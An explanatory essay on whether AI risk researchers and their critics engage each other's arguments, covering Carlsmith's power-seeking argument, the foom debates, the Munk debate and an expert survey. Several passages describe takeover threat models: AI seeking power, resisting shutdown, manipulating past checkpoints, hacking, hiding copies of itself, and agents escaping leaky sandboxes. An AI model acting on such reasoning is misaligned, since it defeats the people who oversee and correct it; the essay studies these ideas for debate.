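# Do AI risk researchers and their critics take each other's arguments seriously, and what would a productive debate need?

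## Who disagrees about the danger of AI, and what exactly do they disagree about?

AI risk researchers and their critics disagree about whether advanced AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and how likely that is. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The researchers think the risk is substantial. Their critics, who come from economics, AI science, philosophy and the study of technology's social effects, doubt the researchers' arguments.

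Distinguished scientists disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause human extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and a pioneer of neural networks, puts the risk at 10 to 20%, according to Business Today. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner from the same field, is not worried about it, according to the headline of Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, infer from this disagreement that at least one set of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong. That seems right, but time alone may not reveal which set it is, because even someone who puts the risk at 10% thinks humanity will probably survive.

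### The positions

Risk researchers disagree with one another more than outsiders tend to assume. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told the broadcaster TVW that building superintelligence (AI far smarter than all humans) with current methods "would go catastrophically wrong". In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%. A year later, he raised his estimate to more than 10%. He called the number highly unstable.

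They also expect different routes to disaster. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) take scenarios in which all or almost all humans die and sort them by who intended that outcome: a state, an institution, an individual, an AI system, or nobody. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) allows that humans could gradually and permanently lose power without any civilization-scale disaster along the way.

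Economists who enter the dispute usually reason from the history of earlier technologies. Many of them doubt that AI will cause explosive growth, meaning economic growth about ten or more times faster than today's. Some also doubt that it will cause a catastrophe, which is a separate question. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor named an outlook that appeals to many of these economists. They call AI "normal" because they liken it to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal but took decades to do it because firms and institutions had to reorganize around them. The economist Batabyal (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, finds their case compelling.

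AI scientists who reject the danger have different reasons. LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks that large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are not a viable path to human-like intelligence, as Alliancy reported in *Pour Yann Le Cun, "les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine"* (2026). But he is working on another design that he hopes will get further. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, objects to the vocabulary. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview with Cerf (2026), he called "superintelligence" a science-fiction term, and he prefers to study AI as an economic and social phenomenon.

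Other critics think attention should go to the harms AI already causes, including biased decisions, misinformation and the loss of privacy. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher, regards talk of extinction as a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* similarly argued that doomsday talk helps technology companies and lets a narrow group of executives dominate the discussion of regulation.

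Arranging these people on a line from optimist to pessimist makes little sense. Gebru and Scher would land close together, since both think the industry is doing something seriously wrong, yet she doubts the scenario that worries him. Narayanan and Kapoor would land in the optimistic half, although they expect AI to bring inequality, mass surveillance and large job losses in particular occupations unless people act. LeCun calls the idea that AI will erase a fifth of jobs "ridiculously stupid", according to Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), but he fears that a few companies will control the AI through which everyone gets information. The journalist Thompson (2026) gives a better picture in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, which contrasts the normal-technology view with those of both AI's boosters and its doomers.

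Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, list many questions on which opinions vary separately, including whether anyone can quantify intelligence, whether AI will soon do most economically useful tasks, how much people can steer a technology's course, and whether AI companies profit from talk of extinction. They think one difference lies near the root of the quarrel between people who work on loss of control and people who work on present harms. The first group thinks continued progress will eventually make uncontrollable agents possible, while the second gives that a negligible chance in the foreseeable future. Values also matter, because someone who wants to protect the largest number of people, including future generations, will rank the problems differently from someone who puts the worst-off first, even if they agree on every probability.

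### The argument for catastrophe

Carlsmith's report contains the most useful statement of the basic argument, because he broke it into premises that a reader can reject one at a time. He gives six. Merging his first two, on whether people can build such systems and whether they will want to, leaves five:

1. Capability: people will be able, and will have strong incentives, to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as scientific research, strategy, engineering and persuasion. The systems will make and carry out plans, and they will represent accurately what gaining power over humans would bring about.
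2. Alignment difficulty: it will be much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that have this flaw but look attractive enough to deploy.
3. Power-seeking: some deployed systems will seek power in unintended and high-impact ways. Carlsmith's rough threshold is a trillion dollars of damage.
4. Disempowerment: this will scale until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
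5. Catastrophe: that loss will be an existential catastrophe.

"Alignment" here means getting an AI system's objectives to fit what people want from it. The argument that AI is dangerous relies most on instrumental convergence, the idea that having more resources and not being switched off will usually help an agent achieve its objective, whatever that is. Agents with very different objectives may therefore all have reason to gain power. Carlsmith uses nuclear contamination to explain why this would be worse than an ordinary accident. Contamination is hard to clean up but does not try to spread, whereas a capable agent with a bad objective would work against the people who want to stop it.

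Each premise assumes that the ones before it hold, so the probability of the conclusion is the product of five conditional probabilities. Both sides sometimes forget that a person can therefore find every premise more likely than not and still think catastrophe is improbable. Someone who gives each premise 80% arrives at about 33%, while someone who gives each premise 55% arrives at about 5%.

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) instead asks how humanity might survive, and identifies four main ways: scientific barriers halt progress, people ban the research, powerful AI turns out to have harmless goals, or people reliably detect and disable systems with harmful ones. On this account, catastrophe requires all four to fail. If each fails with probability 50%, independently of the others, the risk is about 6%; at 90% each, it is about 66%. Cappelen and colleagues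 want this framing to shift the burden of proof to critics, who must now say which way of surviving they are counting on. That is a fair request, but the framing does not by itself make the risk larger, because the analyst chooses what goes on a list of ways to survive, just as with a list of steps to disaster, and the four ways may not be independent.

### Which premise each critic rejects

LeCun and Jordan disagree with the argument's capability premise. LeCun's objection concerns present technology and timing, and he expects no human-level AI "for quite a while". This would delay the danger more than refute the argument, since Carlsmith chose 2070 to keep the claims within readers' lifetimes and says that the main arguments do not depend on any particular date. Jordan's objection to the word "superintelligence" also does little to refute the premise, which does not use the word and requires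 only systems that outperform the best humans at certain tasks. Cappelen and colleagues think that even AI of roughly human ability could threaten humanity's survival.

Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, rejects the claim that AI will be hard to align. She does not believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, such as the wrongness of killing everyone. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) offers some evidence for this view. He asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. He then asked whether it would infect all living humans with tumors to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This counts against the old picture of a machine that takes every instruction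 literally, but it is weak evidence about what an agent will do under pressure to finish a task, because a model can describe good conduct without reliably acting on it.

Thorstad's main target is power-seeking, and his objection here is more careful. He separates three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence tend to merge. The first is that power would help with a wide range of goals, the second is that a wide range of intelligent agents would in fact pursue it, and the third is that they would pursue it to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. He points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he still would not rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The argument for catastrophe needs the third claim, and most of the evidence supports the first. Thorstad grants that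 AI systems will have somewhat wrong goals, but he wants a reason to think the error will be large enough for a system to accept the ruin of humanity in pursuing them.

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly dispute the claim that AI will disempower people. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, which LeCun would not say of current methods, but they distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People can withhold power from a capable system by auditing it, monitoring it, giving it access only to what its task requires, and building in fail-safes. They also expect employers to insist on these controls, because nobody would give a more responsible job to a robot that stole paperclips when told to fetch some quickly. The psychologist Steven Pinker says more bluntly that the way to deal with a doomsday computer is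 not to build one. Swoboda and colleagues answer that a true superintelligence could persuade or manipulate its way past many such checkpoints. Their answer assumes a great deal of capability, so the disagreement about control is partly a disagreement about capability.

Very few critics focus on the catastrophe premise, although a philosopher could hold that a future without humans would be no loss. But definitions of catastrophe differ. Carlsmith counts permanent disempowerment, Swoboda and colleagues propose counting mainly extinction, and Cappelen and colleagues include the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices but exclude a world where AI governs and leaves private life largely alone. So two people could agree about everything that will happen and still report different probabilities of "existential catastrophe".

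The complaint about distraction does not dispute any premise of the argument for catastrophe. It concerns where attention and money should go, so it could be correct even if the risk were real, and someone who makes only this complaint has not yet said whether the argument is sound. Swoboda and colleagues examined the complaint and found its factual claims largely unsupported. For instance, they saw no evidence that talk of extinction had caused the boom in AI investment. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause in AI development, so a critic might want an independent assessment.

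### Capability, growth and control

Much of the confusion comes from treating three disputes as one: how capable AI will become, what capable AI will do to the economy, and whether it will stay under human control. The first premise of the basic argument is about capability, and the next three are about control. The argument doesn't mention economic growth. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by risk researchers at the AI Futures Project, shows how easily these subjects mix. It disputes several claims, including that adoption will be slow, that there are speed limits on AI progress, that superintelligence is impossible, and that control is enough without alignment.

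The term AGI (artificial general intelligence) also causes confusion because people define it differently. Swoboda and colleagues use it for systems that perform well across a wide range of tasks, as humans do. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a definition on which AGI can do all economically valuable tasks. They note that the set of such tasks keeps changing, since automating a task tends to make it cheap and people move to other work. An economist who doubts that AGI in this economic sense will arrive soon may not disagree with a computer scientist who expects AGI soon in Swoboda and colleagues' sense.

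A view on growth does not settle a view on catastrophe. Suppose the economists who expect modest growth are right, and hospitals, courts and factories take decades to adopt AI while national output grows about as fast as before. A small group could still use an AI model to help design a pathogen. Swoboda and colleagues describe this route to catastrophe and distinguish it from the scenario of AI going rogue, which usually assumes AGI. They cite a 2022 demonstration in which researchers easily repurposed a drug-discovery system to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. Bottlenecks, the tasks that are hard to speed up and that limit total output however fast the others become, are a good reason to expect slow growth. They offer much less protection against such an attack, because an attacker needs only a few tasks to go well. Something similar applies to loss of control, since Carlsmith's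 dangerous systems have to be better than people at research or persuasion but don't need to be able to do manual work such as plumbing.

Even if AI did most research and office work and output grew faster than it ever has in any country, humanity could survive if the systems had no goals that conflicted with human interests, or if oversight caught the ones that did. Cappelen and colleagues describe both of these survival stories and consider each difficult to achieve, because of conflicting goals and the limits of safety mechanisms. Rapid growth is not evidence that people will fail at either.

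A forecast of slow growth should probably still lower a person's estimate of the risk of catastrophe somewhat, because slow adoption gives people time to notice and correct faults. When adoption is rushed, people may hand over decisions to AI systems that nobody has checked. How much the estimate should fall depends on which route to catastrophe the person had in mind, and for the pathogen it should fall very little.

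### Why the dispute matters more in late 2026

Governments and companies now have to act on these disagreements. Over the summer, AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into outside companies' computers. In September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for the leading laboratories to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI publicly backed him, as Business Today reported. President Trump called the fears a hoax, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said no slowdown would happen. LeCun blamed the incidents on leaky sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents, according to Constantin (2026), in *'I think he's completely deluded'*. A government cannot easily compromise between these views. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that restricting powerful models to a few companies might help contain a superintelligence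 but would concentrate power if AI is a normal technology, and that making the models widely available has the opposite risk.

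## Do the two sides answer each other's arguments?

Risk researchers and critics each accuse the other side of ignoring their arguments. Checking the accusation requires some idea of what taking an argument seriously involves. Four tests seem fair to both sides:

1. Restatement: can a person state the opponent's argument in a form that the opponent accepts?
2. Strongest version: does the person answer the best form of the argument, or only an easy one?
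3. Reply: when the opponent answers an objection, does the person deal with the answer or just repeat the objection?
4. Estimate: does the person say how far the argument moved their own probability, even if it did not move at all?

Officials who cannot judge the arguments themselves can learn something from whether an argument has held up against informed criticism, and people who fail these tests are unlikely to offer that kind of criticism. The tests don't show who is right, however. A patient, well-read opponent could still be wrong, and LeCun could be right about language models even if he had never read a paper on alignment.

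### How well AI experts know the argument

People can't restate an argument they haven't encountered. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed AI experts to find out how many had encountered the argument for AI risk. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. Two thirds of the respondents were academics and about a sixth worked in industry. Around ten were AI safety researchers, mostly from the fellowship program where Field did the study.

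Respondents rated their familiarity with four ideas from safety research and four from ordinary machine learning. Besides alignment and instrumental convergence, the safety ideas were scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise AI systems that become more capable than their supervisors, and coherent extrapolated volition, the proposal that AI should do what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed. These are the shares who knew at least a little about each idea, beyond having heard its name:

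| Idea | All respondents | Academics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI alignment problem | 67% | 70% |
| Scalable oversight | 42% | 37% |
| Instrumental convergence | 37% | 30% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 23% | 20% |
| Machine learning algorithms | 100% | 100% |
| Logistic regression | 98% | 100% |
| Markov random fields | 59% | 56% |
| Empirical risk minimization | 57% | 74% |

In Field's survey, 21% of the experts knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 37% knew at least a little about it. The abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it. Even 37% is low for the idea on which the argument for catastrophe relies most. But the lower half of the table is a reason for some caution, because about two fifths of these experts had at most heard of two standard terms from their own field. People can also know an idea without knowing its name. Just over half of the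 respondents agreed that drives toward self-preservation and control will emerge by themselves in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts.

Respondents who were more familiar with AI safety concepts tended to be more concerned about AI risk, though the link was weak. The better they knew instrumental convergence, the less they agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was -0.23, so familiarity accounts for only roughly 5% of the variation in answers. Of those who knew scalable oversight, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs", compared with 41% of the others. However, only about 25 respondents knew it, so the 15% is about four people.

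Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. The correlation between knowing AI safety terms and worrying about the risk can't support that, because people who are already worried have a reason to read about AI safety, while someone who thinks human-level AI is a century away has little reason to learn the vocabulary. The sample also includes safety researchers, who both know the terms and worry about the risk, so they would produce some correlation on their own.

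The survey did include a small experiment that could have provided more evidence about causes. Field randomly gave each respondent one of four short texts: the computer scientist Stuart Russell on alignment, an older warning by Bill Joy about technology in general, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid scenario of the near future, or a *WIRED* article that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions shifted slightly toward concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people remained in the last part of the survey, so each text had about 22 readers, who each spent a few minutes on it. The experiment doesn't support the idea that knowledge causes concern, but it was too small to be strong evidence against it.

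In the same survey, the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about practical machine learning than the rest. Field did not test anyone's knowledge of economics, so the results don't show whether risk researchers know the arguments that economists rely on. Respondents were also less clearly split into two camps than the public debate suggests. While 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements.

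### The critics' popular arguments

The critics' case has been hard to engage with for a different reason. Much of it exists only in interviews, opinion pieces and social media posts. Swoboda and colleagues found hardly any scholarly publications that develop it systematically, apart from a 2022 paper by Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon. They report no formal search, so this is more an impression than a count. Thorstad's paper and Narayanan and Kapoor's essay now fill part of the gap. Swoboda and colleagues wrote out three of the critics' popular arguments as premises and a conclusion, then assessed each one.

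Swoboda and colleagues reject the distraction argument, which they describe as the view that talk of existential risk distracts people from present harms in four ways. Such talk supposedly increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies turn public attention to the future, and leads politicians to write laws for AI that doesn't exist yet. Funding for generative AI did grow almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues think the release of ChatGPT explains that better. California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, which is roughly the opposite of what we would expect if the argument were right.

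Critics could best reply that attention to present harms may have grown, but would have grown more without the talk of extinction. The paper's evidence of steady search traffic and continued funding for AI ethics groups doesn't rule this out. Swoboda and colleagues acknowledge that there may be some trade-off, since a regulator who makes companies clean biased data may do nothing about existential risk. For this reply to work, however, critics would have to estimate how much attention present harms have lost.

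According to the argument from human frailty, AI can threaten humanity's existence only through human failings such as carelessness, greed or lack of foresight. Its defenders conclude that there is little need to spend much on studying AI takeover, because people can reduce the danger by reducing those failings, which they have good reason to do anyway. Swoboda and colleagues think the argument contains an important truth, but they reject the conclusion. People may have to study takeover scenarios to learn which failings matter, and they can do that while also working to reduce the failings. Swoboda and colleagues also see a risk that defenders will call every possible disaster a human failing, in which case "reduce human failings" would no longer be specific advice.

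A defender could avoid this by naming the measures. For example, a critic could propose specific rules on who may give an AI system access to weapons, laboratories or its own training code, and then ask risk researchers to describe a catastrophe that none of the rules would prevent. The two sides could then argue about particular safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor's case for auditing and limited access comes close to such a proposal.

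The checkpoints argument is that humanity will have several chances to stop a dangerous superintelligence. People can decline to build it, keep control of the resources it needs, stop short of automating the whole economy, keep it away from weapons, and switch it off. Swoboda and colleagues see little promise in any of the chances that come after it is built, because a superintelligence could get weapons by hacking, earn money on financial markets and hide copies of itself. They take the first chance, declining to build it, more seriously. But developers would have to recognize a dangerous system in advance and agree among themselves to stop, and no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023. That is weaker evidence against such an agreement now that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly favored slowing down.

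The critics' best reply is that this assessment starts from a fully developed superintelligence. Before there is a system that can outwit everyone, there will probably be many that can outwit some people some of the time, and some will get caught. Whether this protects humanity depends on how quickly capabilities grow between the first systems that people catch and the first that they can't, a question that definitions of superintelligence don't settle.

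Swoboda and colleagues don't attempt the restatement test. They say they are not much concerned with interpreting the critics' writing accurately, and they don't attribute the reconstructed arguments to anyone. That is a sensible way to study arguments, and in places they improve on what the critics said. But no critic has to accept the reconstructions. They also chose the three arguments for their popularity, and Thorstad's objection to the power-seeking premise is stronger than any of them.

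### Hanson and Yudkowsky on sudden self-improvement

In late 2008 Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued on a blog for several weeks. They debated whether an AI could improve its own abilities so quickly that a single project would overtake the rest of the world. They called this "foom", and Yudkowsky thought it could happen within weeks or even hours. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. A page of the same name on LessWrong, a forum where many risk researchers write, records an in-person rematch in June 2011 and another post by Hanson in 2014.

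Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool, which uses its tools to make better tools, keeps the improvements to itself, and plans to emerge when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that it had even a tiny chance. His real example was Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. By 1968, Engelbart's team was demonstrating the mouse, video conferencing and email. If any group could have pulled away from everyone else by improving its own tools, it was probably Engelbart's. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

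Yudkowsky answered this argument by asking how Engelbart's team differed from earlier cases in which something did take over, such as human brains. He proposed that what matters is how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further improvement, which he called "recursivity". A computer mouse makes an engineer's work easier but doesn't change the engineer's brain, whereas an AI that rewrites itself changes the system that does the rewriting. He later wrote a separate post about the example, titled "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive".

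The exchange also shows how someone can pass the restatement test. Hanson had used "unfriendly" for an innovation that lets one competitor dominate the others. Yudkowsky objected that he used the word to describe an AI's goals, so even the most powerful mind in the world could be friendly. Hanson apologized and rewrote the sentence. Yudkowsky then accepted Hanson's whole list of conditions that let one competitor pull far ahead, and suggested more. Hanson added many of them, but he wasn't sure he understood recursivity. The printed list leaves it out, even though it was one of the factors Yudkowsky mostly focused on.

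Hanson and Yudkowsky never settled the question that mattered most, which was how large the returns to self-improvement would be. Hanson's opening question was really about this. If an AI uses its intelligence to become more intelligent, each gain could make the next one bigger or smaller. Near the end of the debate, Hanson published a post called "What Core Argument?", and Yudkowsky's next post was "What I Think, If Not Why". Five years later, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to make the problem more precise by asking about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", but he still presented it as a set of open questions.

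Part of the trouble was that Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about what counts as evidence. Yudkowsky was astonished that anyone would compare Engelbart's mouse to a self-improving AI. In a comment on Yudkowsky's post *Whence Your Abstractions?* (2008), Hanson replied that everything is new at some point, and that people always make sense of it with ideas they got from older things. He said his own ideas came mostly from research on economic growth. That is a good answer, but it leaves open whether ideas about economies apply to minds.

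Later developments counted against both Yudkowsky and Hanson. Yudkowsky had expected clever algorithms to matter far more than raw computing power, but much of the progress since then came from using more computing power. Hanson had admired Cyc, a project to give computers common sense by typing in facts by hand, but systems that learn from data have far surpassed it. Yudkowsky has since written that AI advanced and generalized earlier than the view he defended against Hanson implied. Hanson acknowledged in 2011 that Cyc might have had the wrong content or format. Neither man gave a new probability, but both went further than most people do on the estimate test.

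### The Munk debate

In 2023 the Munk Debates, a Canadian series of public debates, had four well-known scientists debate the statement "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, and the physicist Max Tegmark defended it, while LeCun and Mitchell opposed it. Before the debate, 67% of the audience agreed with the statement, and 92% said they might change their minds.

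Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who sided with Bengio and Tegmark, identified five ways in which the speakers talked past each other:

- Prevention. LeCun saw no existential threat because people would solve the problem, while his opponents wanted people to acknowledge the threat so that they would solve it. Byrnes compares this to fire in a city. An outside observer can say that fires rarely spread, but the fire chief still has to treat them as a serious danger.
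- Timing and technology. The speakers argued about how soon dangerous AI might arrive and whether language models would lead to it. The statement mentioned neither.
- Mood. Both sides made substantive points in ways that also made the other side look bad.
- Policy. They slid from whether there is a danger to what governments should do about it. Byrnes thinks the danger is very large, and yet he weakly opposed a proposed ban on large training runs.
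- Priorities. In her opening and closing statements, Mitchell called the subject a dangerous distraction from misinformation and bias. This assumes that the risk is tiny, which was the point in dispute.

Bengio and Tegmark did answer LeCun's argument that people will solve the problem. They said this is a reason to take the threat seriously, and they seem right on the wording of the statement. It's odd to say there is no danger if the danger stays small only because people work hard on it.

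The two sides never finished arguing about whether a distant danger counts as an existential threat. Mitchell said that AI capable of threatening humanity would not arrive in the foreseeable future, but she never said how many years she meant. Bengio and Tegmark thought superhuman AI might be 5 to 20 years away. LeCun expected a different technology to produce human-level AI but gave a similar range, so on timing he was closer to his opponents than to Mitchell, his partner. Byrnes thinks a danger 60 years away would obviously count as an existential threat, since nobody would deny that term to a giant meteor on course to hit the Earth in 2123. He blames his own side too, because Bengio came close to conceding that the worry depends on short timelines.

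Byrnes is a partisan, but his complaint about priorities is less one-sided than it looks. He admits that money and careers devoted to one problem are not available for another, and that advocates for different causes compete for status. He asks people to compare the problems by estimating how likely each one is and how bad it would be. Mitchell could reply that nobody can estimate the probability of extinction well enough to make that comparison. As Byrnes reads her, she wanted a mathematical model already validated by evidence, a stricter version of the economist Tyler Cowen's demand for a formal model.

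Outside the debate, Byrnes did better at answering the strongest version of LeCun's argument. He thinks their main disagreement is technical. LeCun believes he knows roughly how to build human-level AI that stays subservient to people. Byrnes wrote a detailed critique of LeCun's published design, arguing that it would produce systems with their own goals and no regard for humanity. That level of technical detail would have been hard to reach on stage in front of a general audience.

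### Hanson and Shapira

Hanson debated foom again in 2024, for two hours, with Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*. Unlike the usual economist who doubts AI, Hanson accepts that growth could be explosive. He sees economic history as a series of growth eras, each with a much shorter doubling time than the last, and he thinks the next one could cut the world economy's doubling time from about 15 years to about two months. But he denies that one AI would get all of that growth. Farmers and factory owners grew rich by copying innovations and trading with others, and he expects AI systems to do the same. He also thinks human-level AI could be a century away, because he measures progress by how much human work machines take over.

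In a 2023 essay, Hanson put the probability of foom at well below 1% because it requires too many unlikely things to happen together. An AI would have to find a far faster way to improve itself, and that method would have to work for many kinds of task and keep working through enormous gains. The AI would also have to become an agent with goals, those goals would have to change radically, and its owners would have to miss all of this despite testing and monitoring it. Shapira counts seven such assumptions. If they were independent and each had a probability of 50%, the probability that all seven were true would be about 0.8%.

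Shapira answered that the assumptions aren't independent. If an AI has improved a thousandfold and has goals that conflict with ours, it becomes much more likely that monitoring has failed somewhere along the way. This dependence greatly changes the result. If each assumption has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the combined probability is about 21%. Carlsmith also multiplies conditional probabilities in his case for taking the risk seriously, so risk researchers can object only to the numbers, not the method.

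Hanson had already given a good reply to this in an earlier written exchange. An AI becomes vastly superior only after its rapid growth, so its superiority can't explain why its owners didn't notice the growth when it began. Swoboda and colleagues leave the same gap in their answer to the checkpoints argument. Risk researchers can fill it without circular reasoning by pointing to ordinary negligence. The Heartbleed flaw, for example, went undiscovered for about two years in software that much of the internet relied on. Hanson might answer that a bug in a few lines of code is easier for a firm to miss than a product becoming a thousand times more capable. Here the two sides were answering each other's replies.

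Shapira and Hanson made less progress on why humans came to dominate the planet. Shapira credits the individual human brain and infers that a better brain would quickly achieve much more. Hanson credits culture, meaning people's ability to copy and pass on what others have discovered, so he doubts that a single mind could quickly get far ahead of the rest. Shapira later wrote that he should have pressed this point harder.

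Shapira and Hanson dropped an argument about training in their debate. Developers make chatbots more helpful by training them on people's ratings of their answers. Shapira thinks this will fail once AI produces work that people can't judge, such as a huge program with a long manual. Hanson didn't give a substantive answer. After the debate, Shapira guessed that Hanson would say the method needn't be perfect because people can keep adding to it. Whether the method will keep working may be the most important question for the alignment premise.

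Both men took the restatement test more seriously than most people in this dispute. Shapira had practiced stating Hanson's position before the debate and still found that he hadn't anticipated all of it. In 2023 he had given Hanson's summary of the foom scenario a passing grade, but he objected when Hanson compared the worry to Pascal's wager, in which a tiny chance of an enormous loss outweighs everything else. Many risk researchers put the chance at 5% or more, which isn't tiny. On the estimate test, Shapira remained unconvinced by Hanson's method, but he said what would lower his probability, such as learning that today's AI is still at least 50 years from human intelligence.

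Hanson concentrated on foom because, when he polled his Twitter followers, most of them named it as their main fear about AI. But his objections to foom don't refute the argument for catastrophe, because none of Carlsmith's premises requires a single AI or a sudden jump. Hanson does discuss slower scenarios, and argues that makers and customers will choose and test the values of AI systems, and that competing advisers will protect people from manipulation. Those arguments deserve more attention than they have had. According to AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, he also asks what share of the people who think the risk is large think so for the same reasons, which is a fair question that a survey could answer.

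### Who answers what

In the debate over sudden self-improvement, both sides pass the first three tests. Hanson, Yudkowsky and Shapira understood each other well enough to find where they disagree. But they are only three people, and Hanson's views are unusual among economists.

The two sides answer each other less well on human control of AI. Too often, critics list safeguards without explaining how people would supervise work they can't evaluate, and risk researchers reply by imagining an AI that can defeat any safeguard.

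Critics argue poorly about timing. Several use the claim that AGI won't arrive soon to answer the argument for catastrophe, but it only answers people who predict AGI within a few years. The complaint that AI risk is a distraction has a similar fault, and risk researchers and sympathetic philosophers have examined its claims more carefully than the critics who make them.

Risk researchers respond least well to the evidence from economic history. They usually answer that superintelligence would be unlike anything before it. This may well be true, but it doesn't address economists' legitimate question of how much weight the history of growth should still get.

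People on both sides explain at length why an opposing argument fails, but almost nobody says that one changed their estimate of the risk, for example from 20% to 15% or from 1% to 2%.

Most of this record also comes from risk researchers. Yudkowsky's institute published the 2008 debate, Byrnes and Shapira wrote their accounts as participants in the dispute, and Field worked in an AI safety fellowship. Critics may have answered more arguments than these sources show, and they would probably judge the debate by other exchanges.

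## Is it fair to ask for a formal model of AI catastrophe?

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, wants risk researchers to publish models of the disaster they fear, as climate scientists and epidemiologists do. He made this challenge in 2023 on Russ Roberts's podcast, EconTalk. According to the episode description Cowen (2023) posted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, he thinks people who expect AI to destroy humanity need to make a more convincing case. He also thinks they are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state because of an uncertain danger.

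Cowen told Roberts that he had asked many well-informed people for a mathematical model of how the world would end. As far as he could tell, nobody had built one in about 20 years of serious discussion. He said people may dislike the models of climate change or COVID, but they can examine the assumptions, and researchers can test the results against data. He said he was inviting risk researchers into the scientific discussion, not dismissing their idea.

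Asking for a formal model of AI catastrophe means asking researchers to state their assumptions where others can inspect them and to test the model against data. It's fair to ask for the assumptions, and researchers can provide them. Testing the model is much harder. An epidemiologist can use thousands of cases to estimate how many people each patient infects, forecast the spread, and check the forecast a month later. Nobody has comparable data on how often superhuman AI systems take over. Researchers can test only parts of the model, such as how fast AI systems are improving or how often monitoring catches an AI system that misbehaves in an experiment.

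Nuclear war is probably a better comparison than COVID. Physicists have good models of how a bomb explodes, but nobody has an equally good model of whether a country's leaders will build or use one. Analysts rely on history, judgment and war games to assess those decisions, and few people conclude from this that the danger isn't serious. So a reasonable version of Cowen's challenge would ask for explicit assumptions, data where they exist, and a clear label on every guess. Critics should meet the same standard, because "AI will probably turn out well" is also a prediction, and Cowen offered no model of it.

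### The argument from uncertainty

Cowen also has a second argument, which is separate from the request for a model and sits awkwardly with it. Cowen (2023), in *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. Nobody is good at predicting the medium-term or long-term effects of radical new technologies. When printing began, no one had any real idea of the changes it would bring.
2. AI is a radical new technology.
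3. So every specific scenario for AI's distant future is unlikely, including the one in which it destroys humanity.
4. People who argue about the subject for long become too pessimistic, because it is easier to describe how everything ends than how a complicated society holds together.
5. Stopping AI would not preserve the world as it is. The long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway, China might build the technology instead, and international cooperation isn't a realistic option.
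6. So society should go ahead.

Cowen still supports alignment work and has funded some of it. But if his first premise is as strong as he makes it sound, no model of AI catastrophe could satisfy him, since it would have to predict what he says nobody can predict. He could answer that this is why nobody has produced a good model. But then his request for a model is more a way of making that point than an invitation to build one.

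The blogger Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to say that a situation is completely uncertain and then conclude that it will be fine. If astronomers saw an alien starship 100 miles long heading for Earth, nobody could predict what would happen next, and nobody would find that reassuring.

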